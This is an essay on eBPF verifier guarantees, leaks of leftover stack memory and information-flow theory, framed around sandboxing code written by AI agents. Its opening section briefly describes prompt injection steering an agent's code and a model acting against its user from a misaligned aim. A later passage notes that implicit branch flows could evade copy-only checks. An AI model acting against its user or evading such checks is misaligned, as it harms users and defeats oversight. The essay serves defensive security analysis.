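# Do verifier-checked sandboxes for AI-generated code also need information-flow checks?

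## What a verifier-checked sandbox is, and what the Linux verifier checks

A sandbox is a way to run a program without trusting it. Most sandboxes limit what the program can reach while it runs. Some also refuse to start the program unless an automatic checker, called a verifier, can first establish that it has certain properties. A sandbox that relies on such a check for at least part of its protection is a verifier-checked sandbox. The best-studied example is part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which uses a verifier to decide whether to run small programs that come from outside the kernel. More people are now interested in the idea because AI systems write and run a lot of code that no person reads first.

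### Why agents run code, and how it goes wrong

An AI agent here means a language model that uses tools to work through a task in steps. Running code is among the most useful of those tools. If a user asks which customers in a large spreadsheet stopped ordering last year, the agent will do better to write and run ten lines of Python than to read forty thousand rows and guess. If the user wants a bug fixed, the agent has to run the tests to find out whether the fix worked. The agent writes the code during the task and runs it seconds later, usually without review.

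Some AI-generated code will contain plain mistakes. The spreadsheet script might delete the wrong file, loop forever, or write customers' addresses into a log that the whole company can read. Another danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads to steer the agent. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a supplier's invoice as the same kind of input, and it cannot reliably tell which has authority. Someone who wants the spreadsheet's data could therefore hide a sentence in the invoice that changes the script the model writes. Finally, the model may act against its user with no outsider involved, because training left it with an aim the user does not share.

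Sandbox design depends heavily on whether anyone chose the code with the sandbox in mind. Mistakes are more or less random, but an attacker, or a model acting against its user, can look for a program that satisfies every rule and still does harm. A check that catches nearly all mistakes may therefore do very little against either.

The operator can confine the code while it runs. A container gives a process its own view of files, network and other processes, but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine gives the code a separate kernel on simulated hardware. Network rules restrict which addresses the code can contact. None of these methods depends on understanding the program, so they work equally well on code too complex to analyse.

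The verifier checks a program's code once, before the program runs, and its verdict must hold for every possible input. A bad program therefore never starts, and an accepted one can run at close to full speed because fewer checks remain to be done. But no checker can settle every question about every program, so one that must never accept an unsafe program will have to reject some safe ones.

### eBPF, followed through one small program

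eBPF is a Linux facility for loading small programs into the running kernel. The letters once stood for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", after a tool for filtering network traffic, but people now use eBPF for performance tracing, load balancing and security monitoring as well, and the project's introductory page, *eBPF Documentation*, treats the name as no longer standing for anything. The older way to extend a kernel without rewriting it is a kernel module, which is ordinary native code, and a bug in a module can bring down the machine. An eBPF program also runs inside the kernel. No container or virtual machine separates the two, so the verifier has to do much of the work that confinement does elsewhere.

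Facebook's *syscall tp kern* (2017) is a harmless sample program that counts file openings. An application opens a file by making a system call, a request to the kernel. The sample has four short functions, one each for the start and end of two such calls, `open` and `openat`. Each adds one to a stored number and returns.

The programmer writes this counter in C, and a compiler translates it into bytecode, which consists of instructions for an abstract machine with eleven registers (slots that each hold one 64-bit value) and a small stack. A second program, the loader, runs in user space, the part of the system outside the kernel where applications run. Here the loader is Facebook's *syscall_tp_user.c* (2017), which opens the compiled file and submits it to the kernel through a system call named `bpf`. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes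 what happens next, as of Linux 6.7. The kernel runs the verifier. If the verifier cannot establish that the program is safe, the loader gets an error and the program does not run. Otherwise a just-in-time compiler turns the bytecode into machine instructions, and the kernel returns a handle that the loader uses to attach the program to its event. From then on the kernel runs the counter whenever the event occurs in any process on the machine, not only in the loader.

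eBPF programs share data, such as this count, with user space through maps, which are data structures that both sides can read and write. The sample has two maps, each holding a single 32-bit number. After attaching the counter, the loader opens a file to trigger it, reads both maps and prints the values; a zero means that something failed. A program that needs to report individual events rather than just a total can use a ring buffer, a type of map that works as a queue of records. Maps are the normal, intended way for data to leave an eBPF program.

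The program has little memory of its own while it runs. According to the explainer site Unseel, it has eleven registers and a 512-byte stack for scratch space. The counter needs only a few bytes of the stack, to hold the key it looks up and the starting value of one.

An eBPF program also can't call arbitrary kernel functions. It can call helper functions, which are services the kernel offers to eBPF programs, such as looking up a map entry, reading the clock, producing a random number, or altering a network packet. The available helpers depend on the type of program, so a tracing program and a packet filter get different ones. According to the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, the verifier guarantees that a program calls a helper with valid arguments, but the kernel developers who add a helper have to consider whether it is safe to expose.

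Linux also restricts who may load a program. It divides the administrator's powers into separate privileges called capabilities, and a process normally needs either `CAP_BPF` or full administrator rights to load eBPF code. Tracing programs like the counter also need `CAP_PERFMON`. An administrator can open a reduced version of eBPF to unprivileged processes, but Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, report that unprivileged use is in practice no longer a goal of eBPF. The design therefore relies on the person loading the program being trustworthy, an assumption that looks weaker when that person is passing along code that a model wrote.

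### How the verifier reasons

The verifier first checks the program's control flow. It builds a graph of which instructions can follow which, and rejects programs with unreachable instructions. It accepts loops only if it can prove that they end.

The verifier then simulates the program one instruction at a time, without real data. For each register and stack slot, it records what could be there, starting with its type. A register may be uninitialized, hold a particular kind of pointer (to the stack, a map entry, or a network packet), or hold a scalar, meaning any value the program may not use as a pointer. For instance, adding two valid pointers gives a scalar because the sum is not a meaningful address.

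At the counter program's first instruction, the verifier treats one register as a pointer to the context, a record describing the event, another as a pointer to the stack, and everything else as unwritten. The program stores its key on the stack, and the verifier records that those bytes have been written. When the program calls the map-lookup helper, the verifier checks that the arguments have the types the helper requires. A lookup can fail, so *eBPF verifier* gives the result the type "pointer to a map value, or null", and a program normally cannot read or write through a pointer of that type. The program then tests whether the pointer is null, and the verifier analyzes each branch separately. On the non-null branch, the type changes to a plain map-value pointer, and the program is allowed to add one to the number it points to. On the null branch, the program calls a different helper to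 store the first count, and the verifier follows that path to its end too.

Besides types, the verifier tracks the values each scalar could have, because programs compute addresses. If a program reads a length from a packet and skips ahead by that amount, the verifier must determine how far the skip could go. It keeps the smallest and largest possible values of each scalar, in signed and unsigned form, and tracks individual bits with a pair of numbers, a value and a mask. A one in the mask marks an unknown bit. Where the mask is zero, the bit is known and the value gives it. A byte just read from memory is (0x0; 0xff), meaning that the low eight bits are unknown and the other 56 are zero. If the program then sets one bit by ORing the byte with 0x40, the pair becomes (0x40; 0xbf).

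Arithmetic and branches update these descriptions. If the program multiplies an unknown byte by 14, the result is at most 255 × 14 = 3,570, and its lowest bit is zero because 14 is even. If the program tests whether a number exceeds 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on one branch and a maximum of 8 on the other. A bounds test in the source code narrows the range in the same way on the branch where the access happens, so that the verifier can confirm that the access stays inside the permitted region.

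Every branch can double the number of paths, so checking each one separately would soon become impractical. When the simulation returns to an instruction, the verifier compares the current state with the earlier states at that instruction that it has already followed safely to the end. If one of them covers the current state, the verifier stops following the current path. It also ignores registers that the rest of the program never reads, which makes many more states match.

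Even so, large programs run into the limits. Jia and colleagues looked through the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers made to get safe programs past the verifier. The biggest group, 27 changes, broke up or simplified programs too complex for the verifier to finish analysing. The developers of one in-kernel cache had to split what was conceptually two programs into seven.

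### What acceptance establishes

If the verifier works correctly, a program it accepts accesses memory only within the regions it may use and through pointers of the right type. It calls only the helpers available to its program type, with valid arguments, and it eventually finishes. Gbadamosi and colleagues add other properties, including that the program releases any locks and kernel objects it acquires and never holds two locks at once, which prevents deadlock.

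These guarantees cover only the kernel's safety. For example, the counter reads its number, adds one and writes it back in separate steps, so if two processors handle file openings at the same moment, the total can miss one. The verifier accepts this. Gbadamosi and colleagues explain that it does not look for such races in a program's own map values, because the kernel's integrity does not depend on them.

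The guarantee also depends on what happens to a program after verification. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, gathered known eBPF vulnerabilities from kernel fixes, automated test reports and public records. They found the largest share in the runtime, where programs use real maps, helpers and kernel objects, and fewer in the verifier and the compiler. Some researchers still want to move some of the checking to run time. Huang (2026), in *Research Update*, lists execution limits and the validity of helper arguments among the properties that are hard to enforce by static analysis, and describes a system that works with the verifier to add run-time enforcement. An independent audit of the verifier, summarized in the Linux Foundation's *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF*, found a vulnerability that developers have since fixed.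 The auditors also recommended documenting in more detail what the verifier enforces.

Verifier bugs are a real problem, but even a verifier without bugs would leave open what an accepted program does with the data it may read. Jia and colleagues describe eBPF's safety model as non-adversarial, meaning that it is intended to keep programming errors from crashing or hanging the kernel and does not cover malicious programs. *eBPF Documentation* says the verifier "is not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing."

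One partial exception is "information leak safety", which Gbadamosi and colleagues list among the verifier's goals. By this they mean two rules. The verifier tries to keep kernel addresses out of memory that user space can read, and it rejects reads of stack memory the program has not yet written, though current kernels waive this second rule for sufficiently privileged programs. The first rule is feasible because addresses have a type the verifier can recognize, whereas it treats a packet length, a process number and four bytes of a password all as scalars. It tracks the range of values each scalar could hold, but not whether the scalar is secret.

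Each time a process starts to open a file, the kernel passes the program a record of the call, and one field in the record points to the file's name. Facebook's sample counter never uses that field, but a tracing tool could copy the name into a map through a permitted helper. Administrators run tools like that for good reasons. The verifier would accept such a tool on the same grounds as the counter, even though it sends user space the name of every file that anyone on the machine opens instead of just a count.

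How much can an operator infer about where data goes from the fact that a program passed such a check? If the answer is too little, a sandbox for agent-written code might also need an information-flow check, a check on where data may travel after the program has read it. A simpler remedy might be enough instead, as might isolation so strict that the data has nowhere to go.

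## How accepted eBPF programs disclose leftover stack memory

A tracing program usually reports to user space in fixed-size records. It reserves room for a record on its stack, fills in the fields, and copies the whole record into a map or buffer that user space can read. If the program reserves 80 bytes for a name and the name takes 10, the other 70 still hold whatever the kernel last stored there, unless the program clears them first. This leftover data, called residue, can include kernel addresses because an eBPF program's stack sits in memory that kernel functions also use for their working data.

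The verifier used to reject programs that read stack memory they had not written. Since early 2023 it has accepted them if the process that loads them has enough privilege. The kernel's maintainers made this change on purpose and have defended it several times since.

### The 2023 change

Zingerman (2023) proposed the change in *bpf* to reduce the verifier's workload. Andrii Nakryiko suggested the idea, and Alexei Starovoitov wrote the first draft. Both are eBPF maintainers for the kernel.

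The old rule made the verifier do more work because it kept the verifier from reusing checks it had already done. When the verifier compares its current state with earlier ones, it compares a status for each byte of the stack. One status means the program may never have written the byte, and another means it may have written a value the verifier doesn't know. Other statuses cover known zeros and saved registers.

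Suppose a program fills in an optional field on one branch, skips it on the other, and reads it after the branches join. The verifier might follow the first branch to the end of the program and find no errors. When it reaches the join from the second branch, the field is unwritten. The old rule prohibited reading unwritten bytes, so the verifier could not reuse its earlier result and had to check the rest of the program again. Repeating this pattern in a program multiplies the work. Once programs may read unwritten bytes, the verifier can treat them like any other bytes of unknown value and reuse the first result for the second path.

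Zingerman (2023) reports 30% to 70% fewer states for many test programs. It lists measurements for 13 programs, some from the kernel's test suite and some from Cilium, a networking project that uses eBPF. The count for Cilium's IPv4 load balancer fell from 6,457 states to 2,473. The largest percentage drop, about 78%, was from 17,087 to 3,820. The list excludes every program that improved by less than 30%, so it can't be used to estimate the average gain.

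Zingerman investigated the source of the saving for one program on the list, a test based on a profiler for Python, where the number of states had fallen from 287 to 145. Nearly all of that difference disappeared when the program's source code set two variables to zero at the start. So this program could have had most of the benefit under the old rule by clearing those variables first, which would also have left no residue in them. Zingerman doesn't say in the commit how many of the other programs are like it. Clearing memory also takes a little time on every run, whereas the new rule adds no time once the program has loaded.

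The maintainers argue in one sentence that the change "should not affect safety", as Zingerman puts it. The verifier already assumes that a byte of unknown value can be anything from 0 to 255. If a program uses a leftover byte to compute an address, the verifier requires the same bounds check as for a byte from a network packet, so the leftover byte can't take the program outside its permitted memory, whatever its value. This argument seems right about memory bounds, but it doesn't cover where the byte goes next, and the same program may copy it into a map.

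The new rule applies to programs whose loader holds `CAP_PERFMON`, the privilege that tracing programs need, or full administrator rights. The verifier still rejects uninitialized reads for everyone else. The merged Linux kernel *bpf* commit updated the kernel's tests to reflect this split. Many tests had required the verifier to reject uninitialized reads, and the developers kept most of these by running them without privilege. One of them, "8 bytes leak", now passes only if the verifier rejects the program for an unprivileged loader and accepts it for a privileged one. The developers deleted three others that could not work as unprivileged tests.

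### Two CVEs and an argument about a sanitizer

Two entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concern accepted eBPF programs that could read leftover stack memory. Both fixes still allowed privileged programs to read it.

The first is CVE-2023-52452, which OSV's *CVE-2023-52452* (2024) dates to February 2024. According to the kernel developers' description, reproduced in Red Hat's *CVE-2023-52452*, the verifier was applying the 2023 policy inconsistently. The verifier tracks how much stack a program uses. It accepted reads of unwritten stack memory by privileged programs within the tracked size but rejected them beyond it, when it should have increased the tracked size. The fix made the verifier accept both.

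The same commit also fixed a more serious error. When a program computed a stack position at run time, the verifier could underestimate how much stack the program needed. The kernel would then allocate too little, and an accepted program could read out of bounds, which is a memory-safety failure by any definition. Red Hat scores the entry at 6.7 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scores it at 7.8, mainly because they disagree about how much privilege an attacker would need. The scores cover the whole entry but presumably reflect the out-of-bounds error, since the other half of the fix only removed an unwanted rejection.

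Syzbot, an automated service that runs generated programs on test kernels, found the bug listed as CVE-2024-42063. Some of those kernels include the Kernel Memory Sanitizer (KMSAN), a debugging tool that tracks which bytes of memory the kernel has initialized and raises an alarm when it uses uninitialized ones. In March 2024, syzbot reported several KMSAN alarms about eBPF programs that had passed uninitialized stack memory to a map lookup or deletion. The alarms arose in the eBPF interpreter, which executes bytecode directly instead of compiling it first.

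The maintainers considered two responses in a mailing-list thread (Lau, 2024, *KMSAN*). Martin KaFai Lau, another maintainer, asked whether to initialize the interpreter's stack every time, given that the interpreter is "not very speed sensitive". They chose instead to mark the stack as initialized in KMSAN, the memory sanitizer, without initializing it. The stated reason for the two-line patch (Lau, 2024) is that eBPF allows programs with the right privileges to read uninitialized stack memory. The patch changes only KMSAN's records, so a program can still read the same leftover data from the stack.

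The Linux kernel's own CVE team still assigned the patch a CVE number in July 2024, according to MITRE's *CVE-2024-42063* (2024). The description in NVD's *CVE-2024-42063* opens with the standard statement that developers have resolved a vulnerability, and Red Hat's *CVE-2024-42063 kernel* (2024) rates it as low severity. An administrator who installs the update can mark the CVE as fixed, even though the update closes no leak.

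In April 2024 syzbot raised another KMSAN alarm, categorized as an "infoleak", about an eBPF program that copied uninitialized kernel data into an application's memory. In the thread that followed, also titled *KMSAN*, Starovoitov asked the people who run syzbot to turn such reports off, because "the whole point of bpf is to pass such info to userspace." A developer on the sanitizer's side replied that passing information to user space was fine as long as it was initialized. Starovoitov later repeated that programs with `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON` may read uninitialized stack, and said that Lau's patch had gone in "to shut up syzbot". The other developer then asked whether anyone was supposed to use this feature in production kernels.

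In that exchange, Starovoitov defends letting tracing programs export kernel data. The sanitizer's developer accepts this and objects only when programs export data that nobody chose to export. For example, when a program copies a file name into a map, its author wants the name but not the bytes after it.

Two months later, Wojciech Gładysz proposed a stricter rule in a patch to *kernel/bpf*. The patch responded to another syzbot report, and its stated aim was to make programs initialize the keys they use for map lookups. The code also removes the 2023 exception from the verifier's general check on stack memory that a program passes to a helper. Helpers that publish records go through the same check, so the patch would probably also have affected some programs that export leftover stack data.

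Starovoitov rejected the patch, which made many existing tests fail and contradicted the policy that privileged programs may make these reads. He expected syzbot's reports to continue and said the maintainers would ignore them all, since KMSAN "provides no value here". He ended the reply by asking Gładysz to "focus on fixing real bugs."

### What the Heimdall study found

syzbot's programs are machine-generated tests that nobody would run for their own sake. Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *HEIMDALL*, looked at programs that people do use. Their system, Heimdall, has a language model rewrite an eBPF program from C into Rust, a language with stricter rules about memory, and then compares the two versions. The comparison relies on symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of actual inputs and produces formulas for everything the program outputs. A solver then searches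 for an input on which the two versions disagree. A disagreement can mean that the translation is wrong or that the original has a bug.

This method can also detect leaks of leftover stack memory if the comparison treats every unwritten byte in the C program as an unknown. The Rust version fills those bytes with zeros, so the solver finds a mismatch if an unwritten byte can reach the output.

The study found nine bugs in 115 real programs, each in a different program that the verifier had accepted. Developers have acknowledged and fixed eight. The ninth is in BMC, an in-kernel cache whose developers have been inactive since 2021. Four of the bugs disclose nothing. BMC drops some packets it should let through, two disk-tracing tools cut off the names of commands, and Katran, Meta's load balancer, overwrites a value it was supposed to compare.

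The other five send user space data that the author never meant to send. They do it in two different ways.

| Tool | What it reports | Where the extra bytes come from | Kernel addresses reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| bashreadline | commands typed into the bash shell | residue on the program's stack | yes |
| offcputime | time that threads spend waiting | residue on the program's stack | no |
| filetop | the most active files | kernel memory next to a file name | yes |
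| slabratetop | kernel memory allocations | memory next to a kernel string | no |
| gethostlatency | time taken by host-name lookups | application memory next to a host name | no |

The first two tools publish partly filled records. A bashreadline record has four bytes for a process number and 80 for the text of a command. The program copies the command into the text field and then publishes all 84 bytes, including any that the command didn't fill. Dasu and colleagues found kernel addresses in the unfilled part and used them to work out where the kernel's code was in memory. Linux tries to keep that location secret by loading its code at a different random position each time the machine starts. This defence, called kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR), is meant to keep someone who finds a memory bug elsewhere in the kernel from knowing which addresses to aim at. The leak removes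 that obstacle, but it doesn't by itself give anyone control of the machine. offcputime has the same fault in a 16-byte field for a thread's name, where the researchers saw leftover data but reported no addresses.

The rule against exporting kernel addresses covers only values that the verifier tracks as pointers. The program never handled these leftover addresses as pointers, so the verifier treats them as bytes of unknown value and allows the export.

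The other three tools copy too much. filetop needs only a file name, which is usually short, but it copies 4,096 bytes from the start of the name because its buffer is that size. It therefore also copies nearly 4 KB of adjacent kernel memory. Dasu and colleagues call this the most egregious bug they found, and it also revealed the kernel's position in memory. slabratetop and gethostlatency have the same bug, with copies of 32 and 80 bytes. In gethostlatency, the name belongs to an application, so the adjacent bytes should be that application's data rather than the kernel's.

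All three of these leaks happen because the program copies past the end of the name at the source address. The verifier confirms that the destination has room for 4,096 bytes, but it cannot determine that the name ends after twelve. The copy fills the whole destination and leaves no byte uninitialized, so the 2023 change makes no difference. Of the two address leaks, therefore, only the one in bashreadline is evidence about leftover stack memory. The one in filetop is worse, but it would have happened even if the stack had held no leftover data.

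Dasu and colleagues say that the verifier accepts bashreadline's leak because of the 2023 exception, but there is probably a second cause. When a program asks a helper to fill a buffer, the verifier marks the whole buffer as written; Zingerman's notes on the 2023 patch describe this for one such helper. But helpers that copy text stop writing where the text ends. Shao (2021), in *tools/bpf/bpftool/skeleton*, quotes a comment in the kernel's source that one of them "will likely not fill the entire buffer". The verifier would then count the tail of the buffer as written while it still holds leftover stack data. Both bashreadline and offcputime leak data from such a tail, and both source files carry a copyright date of 2021, two years before the rule changed. syzbot's *AI Trajectory*, a machine-written bug analysis, describes the same gap in another kernel function that copies text. This suggests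 that the old rule would also have accepted both tools and that restoring it would stop neither leak, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The study gives little evidence of how common residue is in eBPF programs generally. Two of the 115 programs leaked it, but all five disclosures came from libbpf-tools, the collection that supplied 57 of the programs. The comparison also failed wholly or partly on six programs because it ran out of time or memory, so it may have missed bugs in them. Still, people use these tools on production machines, and neither their authors nor the verifier caught the bugs.

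### Whether the verifier failed

The developers who fixed the tools evidently agreed that the tools had bugs. The open question is whether the verifier should have caught them.

One explanation for why the verifier accepts these programs is that it was never meant to prevent such leaks. *Keel* (2026), which presents a proof checker for the kernel, lists the verifier's checks as memory safety, bounded control flow and termination. Jia and colleagues describe memory safety in eBPF as access only to preallocated memory that the program reaches through its context or a helper, which prevents null-pointer errors and the corruption of kernel data. A program that reads leftover data on its own stack meets that definition. Dasu and colleagues also place the leak they discovered outside the verifier's "kernel-safety contract" and say that a missing check of this kind doesn't mean the verifier is broken.

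The reasoning behind this answer is that anyone with the privilege to load a tracing program can already read kernel memory with an ordinary helper, so residue gives them nothing new. According to the kernel comment that Shao quotes, an unfilled buffer is acceptable because the program is "probing arbitrary memory anyway" and might as well probe the stack. The comment adds that the helper returns the length of the text, so the program can publish only the filled bytes. On this view, the programmer is responsible for clean output. The argument seems correct when the threat is a loader who wants kernel data.

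The argument that the verifier meets its contract is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has settled what the contract contains. *BeePL* (2025), which describes a language for writing safer eBPF programs, points out that eBPF's safety rules are mostly an implicit understanding among its developers. The paper's formal statement of those rules forbids uninitialized memory access. Gbadamosi and colleagues also list preventing such reads among the verifier's goals. Chen and colleagues call the verifier "the primary security-enforcement boundary", but their examples of violations are invalid memory access, pointer misuse and illegal helper calls. Until February 2023, the verifier also rejected privileged programs that read memory they hadn't written. The maintainers were free to drop that rule, and did so to save work. The verifier does meet its contract, but only because the contract now leaves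 these reads out.

The other answer is that the argument from privilege covers only the person who loads the program, and other people often read its output. An administrator runs a tool like bashreadline to keep a record of commands. The records may go into a log file that a whole team can open, or to a monitoring service that another company runs. Those readers have no right to kernel memory, and the administrator never decided to give them access to it.

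Dasu and colleagues showed that the addresses reach user space, and they point out that an unprivileged user can influence how much residue a record carries. They did not show an unprivileged user obtaining the addresses, so that possibility is an inference. In bashreadline and offcputime, the residue comes after the marker that ends the text. Software that prints text normally stops at that marker, so someone watching the tool in a terminal would probably not see the residue. The risk comes from software that stores or forwards whole records, and no one has measured how often that happens.

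In the 2021 discussion that contains Shao's message, Kees Cook, who works on kernel security, suggested padding a text field with zeros if it was going to leave the kernel. Steven Rostedt, an experienced kernel developer, then asked whether eBPF clears a program's stack, since otherwise a program could read kernel memory that it shouldn't see. He guessed that it does, "otherwise this would be a bigger issue than this patch series" (Rostedt, 2021, in *tools/bpf/bpftool/skeleton*). Yafang Shao had found filler characters such as question marks in the unused bytes, and replied that the guess was right in practice and that nobody needed to worry about a leak through that helper. The kernel addresses in bashreadline's records show that this reassurance doesn't hold in general.

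The two answers are compatible, because one is about what the verifier checks and the other about who is harmed. The second matters more to someone who runs other people's eBPF programs. The privilege argument excuses a leak only if everyone who receives the output could already read kernel memory, and the verifier cannot determine who receives it. The eight fixes changed the tools, and the policy still lets privileged programs read leftover stack memory. Dasu and colleagues confirmed that the verifier in a 6.8 kernel accepts the faulty versions, so a machine with an old copy of bashreadline can keep disclosing leftover memory after kernel updates for as long as the policy remains.

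## Why memory safety does not guarantee confidentiality

Researchers knew long before eBPF existed that a program can respect every limit on what it may read and still leak data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. An operating system can stop the program from reading anything the customer hasn't granted. But the program needs some of the customer's data to do its job, and a limit on reading does not stop it from sending that data to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. Leaks are also harder to notice than wrong answers, because a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence that anything happened.

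Adding a few more rules to the verifier can stop some of these leaks, but confidentiality in general is a different kind of property from memory safety.

### Properties of one run and of two

The verifier's rules about memory are all safety properties. A program violates a safety property at an identifiable point in a single run, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A run is the sequence of states that a program passes through on one execution. For example, a program violates the rule against writing past the end of its buffer at the instruction that makes the bad write. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives another example: a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. A monitor that watches one run can enforce this rule by halting the program at the first forbidden write.

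Unlike memory safety, confidentiality depends on what a program would have printed if the secret had been different. Suppose the secret is 7 and a program prints 7. The program reveals nothing about the secret if it would have printed 7 whatever the secret was, but it reveals the secret if it printed 7 because the secret is 7.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) turned this idea into a definition called noninterference. Among groups of users who share a computer, one group does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from the history would not change the outputs the second group sees.

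Later researchers restated the idea as a comparison between two runs with different secrets, which is easier to apply to a single program. Divide the program's inputs into public and secret ones, and choose an observer who sees only the public outputs. The program satisfies noninterference if

for all t and t′ in T: in(t) = in(t′) ⟹ out(t) = out(t′)

Here T is the set of all possible runs of the program, and t and t′ are any two of them. The public input to run t is in(t), and out(t) is everything the observer sees of that run. The arrow means "implies". The secret input doesn't appear in the formula, so the two runs can have any secrets, but if their public inputs agree, their public outputs must agree too. This simplifies one of several formulas that Clarkson and Schneider compare. They call such a property a hyperproperty, meaning that it belongs to a program's whole set of runs and not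 to each run separately.

### A record with five unwritten bytes

Suppose a program reserves an 8-byte record, with positions numbered 0 to 7. It takes a three-letter word as its public input, writes the letters at positions 0, 1 and 2, and outputs all eight bytes. All three writes and eight reads fall between positions 0 and 7, so no run of the program accesses memory outside the record.

Now run it twice on the word "cat". The only difference between the runs is the residue that earlier activity left in the record.

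| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first run | c | a | t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the second run | c | a | t | 17 | 203 | 5 | 88 | 142 |

The two runs have the same public inputs but different public outputs, so the program violates noninterference. It can disclose up to 40 bits of other people's data each time it runs. If it cleared the record before writing the word, both runs would output "cat" followed by five zeros, and there would be no violation. The tracing tools that published partly filled records had the same fault on a larger scale.

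The example also helps show the gap in the maintainers' argument for the 2023 change. They argued that the verifier already allows for every value a leftover byte could have. This reasoning is sound for safety properties, because a rule that holds for every possible value also holds for the byte's actual value.

Unlike memory safety, confidentiality can hold for a system and fail for a more specific version of it. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A second system always outputs the secret bit, so it reveals the secret every time, even though the first system could have produced the same output. The verifier's "byte of unknown value" is like the first system. The real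 stack holds one particular leftover value, and a program that outputs it is like the second system.

### An authorized secret and the wrong reader

Clearing memory would not prevent the leak in the next example. A payroll program builds an 8-byte record with a staff number in the first seven bytes and a pay grade in the last. The program is allowed to read pay grades because it needs them to calculate salaries, and Ana, the payroll clerk, is allowed to see them too. The program also sends a record to the office's room-booking system, where Ben, the receptionist, reads it. Ben needs only the staff number, but the programmer reused the payroll record, so the pay grade is sent too.

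Every access is in bounds, and the program has written every byte it sends. But if it runs twice for the same staff number, once with a pay grade of 4 and once with a pay grade of 9, Ben sees a different last byte, so the program leaks the pay grade to him. Sending the same record to Ana would be fine. Whether the program violates noninterference therefore depends on the observer, and a rule about which addresses a program may touch does not specify one.

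An information-flow check needs a record of who may learn what. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) introduced the standard way to keep one, which is to give each piece of data a label and define a relation between labels that determines which data may flow where. In one example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories, and medical data may flow only into places whose label includes "medical".

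If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, the relation must also allow it to flow from A to C, since a program could copy it there in two steps. Any two labels also need a join, the least restrictive label that data from both may flow into. When a program combines two values, the result gets the join of their labels. In Denning's example, a report that draws on medical and financial data gets the label {medical, financial}. A lattice is an ordering in which every pair of labels has a join and a meet, the most restrictive label whose data may flow into both.

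A label can also list the people who may read the data. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels in a command shell for AI agents. The join of two of these labels is the intersection of their lists, because only someone who may read both inputs may read the result. In the payroll program, the staff number has the label {Ana, Ben} and the pay grade has the label {Ana}. The record built from both has the label {Ana}, so a check at the point of sending would stop it from going to Ben.

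### Flows through branches

The pay grade reached Ben by a direct flow, in which the program copies a value or computes something from it. A program can also leak data without copying it. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) gives the example of a program that sets y to 1 and then sets y to 0 if x is 0. If x is a secret that is either 0 or 1, y always ends up equal to x, even though the program assigns only public constants to y.

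Denning called direct flows explicit and flows through branches implicit. Information can flow through a branch even when the program skips the assignment inside it. If x is 1, the second assignment never runs, and an observer who sees that y is still 1 learns about x.

Branch flows can leak larger secrets too. The payroll program could test each of the eight bits of a pay grade and set a matching public bit to 0 or 1. Ben would learn the whole grade, although no instruction copied it. Code would seldom do this by accident, but someone trying to evade a check that tracks only copies would try it early on, which matters if an attacker may have influenced the code.

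Noninterference, taken literally, also forbids some releases that everyone wants. The company's total salary bill depends on every employee's pay grade, so publishing the total violates the formula. Practical systems therefore allow declassification, the deliberate and authorized release of secret data. The formula doesn't specify what to declassify, so that is a policy decision. eBPF tracing tools need a lot of declassification because their purpose is to show people data from inside the kernel.

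### Whether a stricter definition of memory safety would be enough

One could object that the first example only looks memory-safe under a lax definition. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) gives this objection good support. It rejects the usual definition of memory safety as the absence of certain errors, partly because people disagree about what counts as an error, and instead defines it by what a programmer can rely on when it holds.

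Their definition is built on a small programming language in which a program can use a block of memory only through a pointer to that block, and cannot forge pointers. An invalid access stops the program with an error, and every new block starts out filled with zeros. They prove a noninterference theorem for this language, and a proof assistant has checked the proof. The theorem covers a program running alongside memory that it can't reach through any pointer. No change to the contents of that memory affects whether the program runs forever, stops with an error, or finishes. If it finishes, the result is also the same, apart from the internal names of memory blocks. Memory safety in this sense is noninterference for memory that the program can't reach.

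The theorem depends on new blocks being filled with zeros. If they kept their old contents, a program could learn about data that it has no pointer to. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues discuss uninitialized memory as one of several ways in which real systems weaken the ideal. Node.js and OCaml, for example, each offer a function that skips the initialization for speed. Such a system loses some secrecy, but it can still keep programs from modifying memory they can't reach, provided that an old pointer left in a block is just a number and can't be used to access anything. eBPF has been in a similar position since 2023, with its verifier treating a leftover kernel address as a plain number.

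The objection therefore succeeds against the first example. It also fits earlier descriptions of the verifier, which once required every program to write a stack slot before reading it. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Kirzner and Morrison, 2021) lists this rule among the verifier's memory-safety checks and explains that it keeps old kernel data from leaking. Under the strict definition, the maintainers gave up part of memory safety when they dropped the rule for privileged programs.

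The strict definition doesn't help with the second example, because the payroll program has a legitimate pointer to the pay grade. The theorem covers only changes to memory that the program can't reach, so it doesn't limit how the pay grade may affect the output. The same is true for any secret that a program needs for its job. An agent's code will often handle such secrets, since users give agents their data to work on.

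Memory safety still matters for confidentiality. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read past the end of a buffer and collect secrets from unrelated parts of the program's memory. A language with bounds checks would have prevented it. Information-flow checks also generally depend on memory safety, because a label on a buffer is of little use if the program can read whatever lies next to it.

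### Checking two runs by looking at one

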